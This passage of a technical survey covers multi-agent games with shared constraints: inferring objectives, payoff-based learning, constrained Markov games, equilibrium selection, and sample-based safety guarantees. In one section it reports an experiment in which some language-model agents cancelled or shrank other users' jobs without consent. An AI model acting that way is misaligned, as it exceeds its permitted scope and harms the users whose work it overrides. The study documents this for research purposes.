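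*Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* estimates rewards and constraints together, with rewards in the outer problem and constraints in the inner one. Matching the demonstrations is not enough to determine whether an agent avoids an action because of its rewards or its constraints.

### When the agents misjudge each other

So far, only the observer has been uncertain. Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, consider agents who are also wrong about each other. In their example, a blue car wants to move into a red car's lane, but each driver misjudges which lane the other wants, and neither makes room. An observer who assumes the drivers know each other's aims would conclude that both want to stay in their lanes.

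The same thing can happen on the link. Suppose each agent computes the variational equilibrium from its own beliefs and takes its share. If the first agent wrongly believes that the second wants the whole link, it takes 1/2. The second agent, whose beliefs are correct, takes 1/4. An observer who assumes that both agents have correct beliefs sees spare capacity and therefore concludes that their targets are 1/2 and 1/4, when they are 1 and 1/2.

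Khan and colleagues fit each agent's beliefs as well as its objective. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, they derive a minimum error for methods that assume shared knowledge. This minimum depends on how much the agents' views of the game differ. But fitting beliefs adds unknowns, and in the link example, modest targets and mistaken beliefs explain the unused quarter of the capacity equally well.

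Agents can also update their beliefs during the interaction. Soltanian and Zhang (2025), in *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning*, study two agents who estimate each other's objectives at the same time. In the usual method, each agent compares the other's action with a prediction and adjusts its estimate to reduce the difference. When predicting, however, each agent assumes that its own objective is already known to the other, which biases the estimates.

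On the link, this mistake can sustain itself. Suppose the second agent believes that the first wants only 0.6. It then computes a variational equilibrium of (0.55, 0.45) and takes 0.45. The first agent assumes that the second knows its true target of 1, concludes that the second wants 0.9, and takes 0.55, as the second expected. Each agent has predicted the other's action correctly, so neither sees an error that would prompt it to correct its false belief about the other's target.

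To remedy this, Soltanian and Zhang have each agent track the other's estimate of it by simulating the other's learning. If the first agent knows that the second believes its target is 0.6, it correctly infers from the 0.45 that the second's target is 0.5. If it instead thinks the second believes its target is 0.8, it infers 0.7, so an error in the assumed belief shifts the estimate by the same amount.

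They tested this on two simulated cars at an intersection, each unsure how aggressive the other was. Out of 300 runs, 12 ended in a collision when each car treated the other as fully informed, and 4 did when each allowed for the other's learning. When each car also chose its movements to correct the other's estimate of its aggressiveness, there were no collisions at the two stronger settings and one at the weakest. Luck could explain part of the drop from 12 to 4, but it is a less likely explanation for the drop from 12 to none.

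In these runs, each car knew the other's learning rule and starting estimates, which a planner would not know about a human driver. Collision avoidance also appeared only in the cars' cost functions, so the game had no shared hard constraint.

### If the observed agents are not at an equilibrium

In the merging, intersection and road-network tests, the observed behaviour came from solving a game. These tests measure whether a method can recover agents' objectives from equilibria, but not whether people play equilibria. The 2016 collision between Google's car and a bus is a real case in which the two did not play an equilibrium, because the car's software wrongly predicted that the bus would yield.

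Fitting costs to a crash that resulted from wrong forecasts gives absurd estimates. In the two-car table at the start of this report, a crash costs each car 100 seconds, and yielding to a car that goes costs 2. An observer who sees both cars go, and assumes they are at an equilibrium, must conclude that a crash costs each of them at most 2 seconds. The observer then attributes the crash to the cars' indifference to crashing, when they had actually forecast each other's actions wrongly.

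*Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) replaces the exact equilibrium with a noisy one, meant to describe human demonstrations that are only roughly optimal. In a common model of this kind, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^(D/T), where D is how much less the first action costs and T is the amount of noise. Suppose drivers go in 1% of cases where the other car also goes. The fitted cost of a crash is then about 6.6 seconds if T = 1 second, and about 94 seconds if T = 20 seconds. An observer could estimate T from other choices whose costs are known, but only if drivers are as careless in those choices as they are in this one.

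*Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) also allows for agents who settle for satisfactory decisions. Its method tracks several local generalized equilibria and uses past observations to infer which one the agents are following.

Agents may also plan well but follow different rules from those the observer assumes. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) uses separate fitting methods for cooperative behaviour, open-loop equilibria and feedback equilibria, in which agents react to what they see. In *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, Li, Chiu and colleagues argue that feedback equilibria are preferable because they can express more kinds of behaviour than open-loop plans.

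The spacing example with w = 2 shows how assuming the wrong equilibrium affects the fitted costs. The robots' targets are 1 and −1. If robot 1 plans as a leader, the robots choose 0.4 and −0.3. An observer who assumes a Nash equilibrium gets robot 2's target right but puts robot 1's at 1.2, and the fitted game still reproduces the observed choices exactly. If robot 2's target then changes to 0, leading no longer gives robot 1 any advantage, so it chooses 0.5 whether it leads or not, but the fitted game predicts 0.57.

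## Agents that learn by repeated play under shared constraints

A planner that infers other agents' objectives still needs a formula for its own objective. A power producer may not have one, because it doesn't know how its output will affect the market price. But it sees its profit after every auction, so if the situation keeps repeating, it can try slightly different actions and shift towards those that earn more. Researchers call this payoff-based learning. A shared constraint makes it riskier, because agents that experiment at the same time may together violate the constraint.

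### Estimating a slope by trial and error

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2018), in *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games*, developed a payoff-based method for games with shared constraints. On the shared link of capacity 1, each agent keeps a current amount, and both keep the same estimate λ of the price of capacity. Each round has these steps:

1. Each agent draws an amount at random from a normal distribution around its current amount, with standard deviation σ, and uses the amount it drew.
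2. It observes its own cost and the excess, meaning the total minus the capacity. It adds λ times the excess to its cost.
3. It multiplies this sum by the distance from its current amount to the amount it drew, and divides by σ². The result is a noisy estimate of the slope.
4. It moves its current amount a small step down the estimated slope.
5. Both agents raise λ if the total exceeded the capacity and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

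Suppose the current amounts are (0.7, 0.3), λ is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. The slope of agent 1's cost, including the charge for capacity, is then −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. The table shows what agent 1 would estimate if it drew an amount one standard deviation above or below 0.7 while agent 2 drew 0.3.

| Agent 1 draws | Cost | Excess | Cost plus charge | One-point estimate | Two-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
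| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.1 | 0.11 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Average | | | | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The steps above produce one-point estimates. Each estimate is far from the true slope, but their average is correct. Agent 2's experiments add noise, which also averages out because the agents draw their experiments independently. Smaller experiments do less harm but make the estimates noisier. With σ = 0.01, the two estimates would be about 9 and −9.

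The two-point estimate removes most of this noise by subtracting the cost plus charge at the current amounts, which is 0.09 here. To measure that value, both agents have to return to their current amounts at the same time, so the two-point estimate needs more coordination.

Neither agent needs to know the other's cost function or action, but both need the same λ. They can get it by starting from the same value and observing the same excess, or from a coordinator who broadcasts it. Because they share λ, the method targets the variational equilibrium at (3/4, 1/4).

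### What the theorems guarantee

In the 2018 paper, Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove that the method converges to a variational equilibrium with probability 1 if the game has a strictly convex potential function. For the shared link, the sum of the two costs is such a function. They assume less when there is no shared constraint, and they give a convergence rate only for that case.

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, no longer need the potential function and prove a rate with shared constraints. They assume that:

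- the shared constraints are linear
- each agent's cost is convex in its own action
- F, the list of the agents' cost slopes, is strongly monotone and Lipschitz continuous
- each agent's own action set is closed and bounded

Strong monotonicity pulls the agents' amounts towards a single point, but it has no such effect on the price λ. The 2025 method therefore adds a regularisation term, which subtracts ελ, for a small ε, each time the agents update λ. This pulls the price towards zero, so if ε is fixed, the price settles too low and the agents on the link stay slightly over capacity. The method shrinks ε over time to remove this error.

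The expected squared distance to the equilibrium falls almost as fast as 1/t^(1/4) with one-point estimates and 1/t^(1/2) with two-point estimates, where t is the number of rounds. To guarantee a tenfold reduction in distance, the agents would need about 100 million times as many rounds with one-point estimates, or 10,000 times as many with two-point estimates. The gradient method for known costs in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* needs about 100 times as many.

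If no agent's equilibrium action is at the edge of its own action set, the factors improve to about 30 million and 3,000. All of these are worst-case guarantees, so the agents may do better in practice, but a producer that bids once a day could not rely on the guarantees.

These theorems guarantee little about the shared constraint during learning. The agents keep each experiment within their own action sets but not within the shared limit. Even when their current amounts are exactly (3/4, 1/4), their experiments exceed the link's capacity half the time, by 0.11 on average if σ is 0.1. The violations get smaller only as σ shrinks. Such violations may be acceptable on a data link, where an overload causes delays, but not for cars that must keep their distance.

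Some assumption about the game seems unavoidable. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2026) study games without shared constraints in which players learn without using each other's payoffs. They construct two games, each with an equilibrium in which players randomise over all their actions, and show that no learning rule in a broad class can settle at both equilibria.

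### Limits on long-run cost

On the link, the agents face the same problem every round. In a Markov game, their actions also change the situation, or state, that they face next. An agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov game limits the expected total of some quantity, such as collisions over a journey, and this total depends on everyone's policy. At an equilibrium, no agent can increase its expected reward by switching to another policy that keeps the total within the limit.

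Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, study the case where the game also has a potential function. One of their examples has a single state and two agents who receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2 plays safe | Agent 2 takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays safe | reward 3 | reward 2 |
| Agent 1 takes the risk | reward 2 | reward 4, cost 1 |

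The expected cost must not exceed 1/2. If the agents take the risk with probabilities p and q, the expected cost is pq and the expected reward is 3 − p − q + 3pq.

Suppose both probabilities are 0.6, so the expected cost is 0.36. If agent 2 stays at 0.6, agent 1 can increase its reward by raising its probability to 0.83, where the expected cost reaches the limit of 1/2. The same holds for agent 2 if agent 1 stays at 0.6. If both switch to 0.83, the expected cost is 0.69, well over the limit, although each agent respected the limit given the other's old policy. Simultaneous best responses fail on the link for the same reason. If the agents take turns, agent 1 moves to 0.83, agent 2 has to stay at 0.6, and the limit holds.

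Charging a price for the cost, as payoff-based learning does on the link, can fail here. At a price of 1, taking the risk together is worth 4 − 1 = 3, the same as playing safe together. Both are optimal at that price, but taking the risk together has twice the allowed expected cost.

A single decision-maker controlling both agents could flip a coin between these two choices, for an expected reward of 3.5 and an expected cost of exactly 1/2. Agents that randomise separately can achieve an expected reward of at most about 3.09 within the limit, when each takes the risk with probability 0.71. Alatur and colleagues use this gap to show that price-based methods, which are sound for a single agent, can return an unsafe joint policy when there are several.

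### Staying within the limit while learning

Alatur and colleagues' algorithm starts from a joint policy that meets the limit. In each round, every agent looks for a nearly best policy within the limit while the others' policies stay fixed, but only the agent with the most to gain switches. Every joint policy they adopt therefore meets the limit.

The agents stop when none of them can gain more than ε/2 by switching to the policy it found. As in Sagratella's method, the potential function limits the number of switches. With n agents, H steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, the limit is 2nH/ε, or 240 switches for two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1. The final joint policy is an approximate equilibrium, at which no agent can gain more than ε.

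This argument assumes that the agents know how their actions change the state. If they have to learn this by acting, they can still, with high probability, keep every policy they try within the limit. This requires that, whatever allowed policies the others follow, each agent has a policy that keeps the expected cost below the limit by some fixed margin.

Learning this way can take much more data than practising on a simulator without having to explore safely. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples required for the guarantee by about 32, compared with 8 on the simulator. Doubling the number of steps multiplies it by about 1,000, compared with 256.

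Agents can also meet a limit on expected cost and still collide. In one simulation, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid from the same corner, with a limit of 0.1 expected collisions per run. They started with a policy that never led to a collision and learned one that led to a collision in about one run in ten. This is unsurprising, because the agents had no reason to stay below the limit.

The algorithm also requires all other agents to hold their policies fixed while one agent learns. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) gives an algorithm in which all agents learn at the same time. Each agent observes only the shared state and its own actions and rewards, and a proximal term keeps its new policy close to its old one. The paper proves convergence to an approximate equilibrium under technical conditions on the constraints.

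### An electricity market with eight producers

*Nonconvex Game and Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025) compares learning with best-response iteration on a larger problem. In an ancillary market, the grid operator pays producers to be ready to correct imbalances between supply and demand. The study uses demand data for January to August 2024 from Germany (around 1,900 MW) and Austria (around 200 MW), with eight made-up producers, five in Germany and three in Austria.

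Each producer submits up to five bids, each with a price and a quantity. The operator accepts the cheapest combination that meets demand in both countries, subject to limits on exports. These limits couple the producers' problems, and Morri and colleagues show that the result is a generalized potential game with non-convex constraints. They compare three approaches:

- sequential best responses
- a single optimisation that maximises the producers' total profit
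- reinforcement learning, in which each producer trains neural networks on the results of its past bids

They ran the learning approach once with all eight producers learning and once with four learning and the other four always bidding their marginal cost. The Gini index in the table measures how unequally the producers share the profit, with 0 meaning equal shares.

| Method | Training time | Time to run the data | Gini index |
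|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | none | 8 hours | 0.43 |
| Total profit | none | 10 minutes | 0.51 |
| Four learners | 1.5 hours | 3 seconds | 0.64 |
| Eight learners | 2 hours | 4 seconds | 0.77 |

The operator paid less when the producers learned, but this doesn't show that learning finds better equilibria, because two of the study's design choices push the results in that direction. In the best-response version, each producer computes its own market price, so, as Morri and colleagues point out, it can bid very high without losing sales. In the learning version, the producers' reward included a penalty for bidding above the market price.

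Morri and colleagues say that the learned outcome is stationary but not necessarily an equilibrium. The best-response outcome may not be an equilibrium either, because the convergence theorem they rely on requires globally optimal best responses. Their game is non-convex, and they used MINOS, a local solver that may not find the global optimum.

The speed advantage is more convincing. Once trained, the learners could run the market under many export limits, though they did not adapt their bidding to each limit. With eight learners, a higher export limit lowered the cost in Germany and left it roughly unchanged in Austria.

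During training, each producer only had to keep its bids within its own capacity and price range. The operator enforced the shared limits when it chose which bids to accept. Learning under a shared constraint is much easier when an outside authority can enforce it in every round.

### Repeating the same task

Robots that share a workspace have no such operator, but they may repeat the same task many times. In *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks*, Pustilnik and Borrelli (2026) use the record of earlier runs to keep every new run safe. Unlike the agents in payoff-based learning, these agents know their costs and dynamics. They learn which joint states lead safely to the goal, and at what cost to each agent.

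The agents always hold a backup, which is a complete joint plan from where they are to the goal. At first this is the previous run. At every time step, they:

1. compute short joint plans that each end exactly at a joint state from an earlier run, from which they could follow that run to the goal
2. discard any plan that breaks a constraint or would cost any agent more than the backup
3. adopt the best remaining plan as the new backup, by a rule they agreed in advance, or keep the old backup if no plan remains

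Pustilnik and Borrelli prove that the agents have a safe way to the goal at every step of every run, and that no agent's cost rises from one run to the next. Neither guarantee requires the short plans to be equilibria, so a solver that returns only a stationary point cannot cause a collision. The whole run need not be an equilibrium either.

The proof assumes a successful first run, a task that never changes, exactly known dynamics without randomness, and reliable communication, so its guarantee may not hold after a gust of wind or a lost message.

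The rule that no agent may end up worse off also limits what the agents can learn. If they first divided the link as (0.7, 0.3), they would keep that division forever, because any other would leave one of them worse off.

In simulation, three agents repeatedly moved around an obstacle while staying 2 metres apart and sharing limits on speed and acceleration. The planner looked for short plans either with equal multipliers only or with 16 different ratios between the agents' multipliers. It chose among the acceptable plans by Nash bargaining or by lowest average cost. The table gives the agents' total cost:

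| Multipliers | Selection rule | Run 1 | Run 5 | Run 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ratios | Nash bargaining | 5,833 | 1,631 | 1,549 |
| 16 ratios | Lowest average cost | 5,833 | 1,663 | 1,588 |
| Equal | Nash bargaining | 5,833 | 1,700 | stopped at run 6 |

Most of the improvement came within five runs, even with equal multipliers. Trying other ratios lowered the final cost by another 9%. Nash bargaining also ended with a lower total cost than the rule that minimised the average cost at each step. This is possible because each choice changes which joint states are recorded for later runs. These results come from a single example, however, and the program is too slow for real-time use.

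### Language-model agents with a common budget

Experiments with language models offer a different kind of evidence, because nobody programs these agents to compute a best response. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each agent serves one user with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers each ask an agent to manage a queue of overnight jobs. The jobs share one budget of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes.

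This environment has a hard shared limit, and doing nothing can exhaust it before any job finishes. In one scenario, four users have jobs that need a total of 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically and together use about 320,000 tokens a minute. If nobody intervenes, the budget runs out after a little over five hours, when the jobs, which take 15 hours, are about a third done.

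Cancelling any one user's jobs would not prevent this at the planned speeds. The agents have to agree on what to drop. For example, they could keep all 40 jobs for an important launch review and five of another user's ten jobs, which would fit because together they use 99 million tokens.

The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible:

| Model | Coordinator | Team that can send messages | Team without messages |
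|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents never acted. The share that acted at least once fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16 for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. The tools also let any agent cancel any job, and GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. A generalized Nash game has no such moves, because each player controls only its own strategy.

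Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised the score at every team size. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead's team even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. The coordinator had been told only to do its best for everyone, so the instructions may explain part of that difference.

Paliskara and colleagues showed that capable agents can waste most of a shared budget when nobody takes responsibility for dividing it. Their results don't test any of the convergence theorems, because the researchers did not measure whether the agents reached an equilibrium, and the agents did not learn from one run to the next.

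*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a simpler test in which agents did receive feedback from earlier rounds. Each agent in a group of nine had one job and could place it on resource A, place it on resource B, or wait. Resource A could complete six jobs and resource B could complete two. These capacities limited how many jobs finished but not what an agent could choose, so the agents could overload a resource.

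When the agents saw a shared record of past successes, nearly all of them chose A (215 of 216 choices with one model). If all nine agents choose A, at least three jobs fail while both places on B stay empty. When few agents would otherwise have chosen A, sharing the record still increased completed jobs by up to 1.8 per group. When most already chose A, it helped less, and for one model it sometimes slightly reduced completed jobs. The record correctly showed every agent that A had more room, but it gave them no way to decide which of them should go to B.

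## When agents act on different equilibria or uncertain constraints

Agents that know each other's costs and compute exact equilibria can still overload a shared resource if they act on different equilibria, as best-response iteration on the shared link showed. If agent 1 takes 1 because it acts on (1, 0), and agent 2 takes 1/2 because it acts on (1/2, 1/2), they take 1.5 in total from a link of capacity 1.

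If agent 1 acts on the equilibrium (a, 1 − a) and agent 2 acts on (b, 1 − b), the total is 1 + a − b. The agents exceed the limit when a is larger than b and leave capacity unused when a is smaller. If each picked an equilibrium at random from the line, they would overload the link half the time, by an average of 1/6.

This cannot happen if every constraint is private. If each agent may take up to 1/2 regardless of what the other takes, every combination of allowed amounts is feasible, including one that mixes two equilibria. A mismatch can still lead to a bad outcome. In the two-car table, each car can always choose either option, but cars that act on different equilibria either crash or both yield.

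Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, simulated robots following trajectories from different equilibria in driving and racing scenes. When the robots did not replan, they collided in most of the cases tested. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) shows a similar failure in a chase, where the pursuer planned for the evader to turn right at the boundary, but the evader had found an equilibrium in which it turned left.

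### Agreeing on one equilibrium

One remedy is to have every robot use the same selection rule. In the method of Engle and colleagues, every robot looks for the equilibrium with the lowest value of an agreed global objective. Their planner searches a graph of joint motions in order of this objective. For each candidate, it checks separately whether each robot has a better path by its own objective while the other robots' paths stay fixed, and it discards the candidate if any robot does. The planner runs in seconds, but building the graph for one overtaking scene took several hours.

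The robots must agree on the details of the objective. In a three-robot merge, Engle and colleagues use the objective (1 − α)J1 + α(J2 + J3), where J1 is the merging robot's cost. Changing α and a penalty for closeness changes the merging robot's behaviour from aggressive to over-cautious. On the link, weights of 1 − α and α on the two agents' costs act like Rosen's weights and select the allocation (1 − α/2, α/2), which sums to 1. If agent 1 uses α = 0.4 and agent 2 uses α = 0.6, they take 0.8 and 0.3, for a total of 1.1.

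Engle and colleagues also point out that the selected equilibrium may favour some robots and give others an incentive to defect. On the link, agent 2 prefers (1/2, 1/2) to any equilibrium that gives it less, so it has a reason to propose a different rule.

Agents that communicate can choose an equilibrium without a rule agreed in advance. If agent 1 announces that it will take 0.8 and agent 2 believes it, agent 2 takes 0.2. If both make announcements, they need a way to decide who gives in. *Noncooperative Coordination via a Trading-based Auction* (2025) proposes an auction for agents that prefer different generalized Nash equilibria, and in *GameChat* (2025) robots negotiate through a dialogue between language models. An autonomous car can seldom communicate this way with a human driver.

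Agents with fixed roles, such as those set by right-of-way rules, don't need to exchange messages during the encounter. *GameChat* also includes a fixed-role strategy, in which the robot closer to a contested passage goes first. In another Nash equilibrium, the farther robot goes first because the closer one expects it to keep going. But if the closer robot entered the passage anyway, the farther one would do better to slow down than to crash, so its threat to keep going is not credible. The distance rule therefore gives a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that the plan remains an equilibrium from every situation that could arise. The rule requires that one robot be clearly closer and that both robots perceive this.

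### Inferring which equilibrium the others follow

In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020), a robot infers the equilibrium from people's movements, a method called strategy alignment. In the main example, a robot and two people cross paths in an open space. The game has eight kinds of local equilibrium. In two of them, everyone circles the middle in the same direction. In the other six, one for each possible order, they pass through the middle one after another.

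The robot starts a local solver from 50 random sets of strategies, which gives 50 candidate equilibria with equal weights. At every time step, it then does the following:

1. It updates each candidate by solving the game again, starting from that candidate's previous solution, and predicts everyone's next position.
2. It compares the predictions with what it observes and raises the weights of the candidates that fit best.
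3. It merges candidates that have become the same.
4. It follows its own part of the candidate with the most weight.

Suppose agent 2 on the link considers the equilibria (1, 0), (3/4, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2) equally likely and then sees agent 1 take 0.7. If the amount agent 1 takes varies around its equilibrium value with a standard deviation of 0.1, agent 2's probabilities for the three equilibria become about 1%, 86% and 13%. Agent 2 therefore takes 1/4, for a total of 0.95.

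Peters and colleagues compared this method with a robot that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it. Over 100 simulated crossings, alignment lowered the costs of the robot and both people. It also made the robot's forecasts more accurate, mostly in the middle of the ten-second horizon, when the agents settle who passes first. Updating one candidate took just under 2 milliseconds, so about 50 fit into each 0.1-second time step. With five agents and 150 candidates, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average.

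The simulated people followed equilibria of the same game that the robot was solving, which real people may not do. The robot cannot recognise an equilibrium that is missing from its candidates. The experiment also penalises collisions in the costs instead of forbidding them, so it does not test alignment under a hard shared constraint.

Peters and colleagues assume that the people already agree with each other, and have the robot adapt to them. If both sides adapt, they can fail to reach the same equilibrium. Suppose the agents on the link take 1 and 1/2, and each aligns itself with the other's latest amount. Agent 1 concludes that agent 2 is following (1/2, 1/2) and drops to 1/2. Agent 2 concludes that agent 1 is following (1, 0) and drops to 0. Each then sees that the other has taken less, so both return to their original amounts and the cycle repeats, as it does with simultaneous best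 responses.

### Replanning and switching

Receding-horizon planning corrects small mismatches. If two merging cars agree on who goes first but expect gaps that differ by 20 centimetres, each soon measures the actual gap and adjusts. A disagreement about who goes first is harder to correct.

Engle and colleagues tested this by having each robot recompute its plan at every step from everyone's current positions. Each robot always chose the equilibrium that was best for itself, and the robots collided in almost all scenarios except simple ones, such as a race in which the cars started far apart. On the link, the same rule makes agent 1 choose (1, 0) and agent 2 choose (1/2, 1/2) at every step, so the total stays at 1.5. The robot test is harsh because the robots never used the evidence that the others were following a different equilibrium.

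Replanning can also cause a car to switch between equilibria. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a slower one, approaching it at 10 m/s, and must move 1 metre left or right to pass. It has two seconds to do this, and at its top sideways speed of 1 m/s it needs one. If passing on the left and passing on the right cost almost the same, small sensor errors can change which side the planner chooses. If the planner changes sides every 0.1 seconds, the car stays near the middle, and after just over a second it can no longer pass on either side, even though each plan was a valid equilibrium when computed.

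Warm starts reduce this switching. A planner can also be set to switch only when the new equilibrium is better by some minimum amount. Either approach may keep the car on its chosen side too long after the other car has started to move toward that side. Engle and colleagues report collisions but not how often the selected equilibrium changed.

### Three ways to state an uncertain constraint

Agents that agree on an equilibrium can still break a constraint that they do not know exactly. Suppose the link's capacity varies from day to day, with every value between 0.8 and 1.2 equally likely, and the agents must choose before they learn it. They could require the limit to hold on average, with a probability of at least 95%, or always:

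| Form | Limit on the total | Variational equilibrium | Chance of overload | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | 50% | 0.125 |
| Chance constraint | 0.82 | (0.66, 0.16) | 5% | 0.231 |
| Worst case | 0.80 | (0.65, 0.15) | 0% | 0.245 |

The last two rows are close only because the capacity never falls below 0.8. If it occasionally dropped to 0.3, the worst-case form would limit the agents to 0.3 every day. *Generalized uncertain Nash games* (2023) studies the worst-case form for linear shared constraints, including uncertainty about how much of the resource each agent's choice uses.

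Expected values appear more often in the agents' costs than in their constraints. *Distributed Forward–Backward algorithms for stochastic generalized Nash equilibrium seeking* (Franci and Grammatico, 2020) extends Yi and Pavel's distributed method to costs that depend on a random quantity, such as electricity demand. The agents estimate the slopes of their costs from samples, but the shared constraints are not random.

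Chance constraints make a game harder to solve because they can make the set of allowed plans non-convex. In *Stochastic Generalized Dynamic Games with Coupled Chance Constraints*, Yadollahi, Kebriaei and Soudjani (2025) replace each one with a stricter constraint on the average, derived from a bound on how far random quantities stray from their mean. They prove that a variational equilibrium of the stricter game is an approximate equilibrium of the original. Their sampling method converges to an equilibrium of the stricter game if F is monotone.

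The replacement can be quite conservative. Suppose the capacity is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. A 95% chance constraint permits a total of about 0.84, but a standard bound of this kind permits only about 0.73. At the variational equilibrium for 0.73, either agent could still lower its cost by about 0.07 without violating the original constraint.

### Guarantees from samples

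In the scenario approach, agents use independent observations of the uncertain quantity instead of a formula for the uncertainty. They require the constraint to hold for every observation and compute an equilibrium. A theorem then bounds the probability that this equilibrium will violate the constraint under a new observation.

For the link, we can derive such a bound by hand. Suppose the agents record the capacity on 1,000 days and keep their total at the lowest value they saw. Let c be the level that the capacity falls below with probability ε. The agents' risk of overload exceeds ε only if all 1,000 recorded capacities were above c, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^1000. Setting this equal to one in a million gives ε ≈ 1.4%. So with 99.9999% confidence, the probability of overload on a new day is at most 1.4%. Averaged over the possible records, the risk is about 0.1%.

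With more complicated constraints, several observations may limit the agents at once. Pantazis, Fele and Margellos (2020), in *A posteriori probabilistic feasibility guarantees for Nash equilibria in uncertain multi-agent games*, prove a bound that depends on k, the number of sampled constraints that form part of the boundary of the allowed set. One function that satisfies their condition is:

- ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N · B)]^(1/(N − k))

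Here N is the number of observations, B is the number of ways to choose k of them, and β is the probability that the guarantee fails. With N = 1,000 and β equal to one in a million, ε is 2.7% for k = 1, 7.3% for k = 10 and 20% for k = 50. The result for k = 1 is weaker than the 1.4% on the link because the formula must also allow for other values of k. In return, the bound holds for every equilibrium of the sampled game, whichever solver found it, provided the constraints are linear.

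If the equilibrium is unique, fewer observations may matter. Paccagnan and Campi (2019), in *The scenario approach meets uncertain variational inequalities and game theory*, count only the observations whose removal would change the equilibrium. They simulated 100 electricity buyers who planned a day's purchases using 500 days of demand data. At most seven of those days affected the equilibrium in any run. For a run with seven, the theorem limited each buyer's chance of paying more than the worst predicted cost to 6.49%, again with 99.9999% confidence. The actual chance was at most 0.16%.

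Their theorem excludes degenerate cases, in which removing several observations together changes the equilibrium but removing any one of them does not. Such cases are common when constraints are not convex, as in collision avoidance. *A Scenario Approach to the Robustness of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems* (2025) gives guarantees without excluding these cases, but only for minimax problems, in which two players have directly opposed aims.

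### Why the bound does not cover a change of strategy

These bounds account for new values of the capacity, but they assume that the agents follow the same joint plan. Suppose the lowest recorded capacity is 0.8. Then (0.8, 0) and (0.3, 0.5) are both equilibria, and the bound covers both. But if agent 1 follows the first and agent 2 follows the second, they take 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 in total, which is over capacity every day.

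The observations must also come from the same distribution as the future values. Recordings of how drivers left room for a cautious car may not describe how the same drivers would treat a more assertive one.

The same group addressed limited changes of strategy in *A priori data-driven robustness guarantees on strategic deviations from generalised Nash equilibria* (Pantazis, Fele and Margellos, 2023), which gives a bound for a whole region around the equilibrium. The region contains only joint plans that satisfy every sampled constraint, so on a full link it excludes any increase in the total. To make room for deviations, the algorithm tightens some or all of the constraints before it computes the equilibrium. Covering every deviation within a distance of 0.1 of the equilibrium would lower the link's limit by about 0.14. An agent that jumps to a distant equilibrium would still take the joint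 plan outside the region.

### Margins

A margin works similarly. If both agents plan for a capacity of 0.9, their total stays within 1 as long as their equilibria differ by no more than 0.1. To stay within 1 under every possible mismatch, they would have to plan for a capacity of 1/2. If they then agreed on the variational equilibrium, they would play (1/2, 0), with a total cost of 0.5 compared with 0.125 at full capacity.

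*Path Planning Games* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2019) converts a collision probability into a distance when position errors are normally distributed. Suppose each of two cars has a position error with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so the error in their relative position has a standard deviation of about 0.28 metres. To keep the total collision risk over 20 time steps below 1%, each step may have a risk of 0.05%, which requires a margin of about 3.3 standard deviations, or 0.93 metres. Adding the risks overstates the total, because a car that drifts too close at one step often remains too close at the next.

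Li and Vorobeychik let each agent choose between larger margins and faster arrival, and approximated the equilibria by best-response iteration. When safety mattered a lot to the agents, collisions were significantly more likely at the equilibrium than in a jointly optimal plan. Each agent counted the harm it would suffer in a crash but not the harm to the agent it hit.

A margin that only one agent uses also changes the game. Suppose agent 1 plans for a capacity of 0.9, agent 2 plans for 1, and they start at (0.7, 0.3). Agent 1 drops to 0.6 to restore its margin, and agent 2 moves up to 0.4. Agent 1 then drops to 0.5, agent 2 takes 0.5, and agent 1 drops to 0.4. They end at (0.4, 0.5), which is now the only equilibrium. Agent 2 has its ideal amount, and only agent 1 is held below its ideal. Any margin above zero has the same effect, because the agents no longer have the same constraint. Agent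 2 doesn't have to know about the margin, although knowing would let it take 0.5 immediately.

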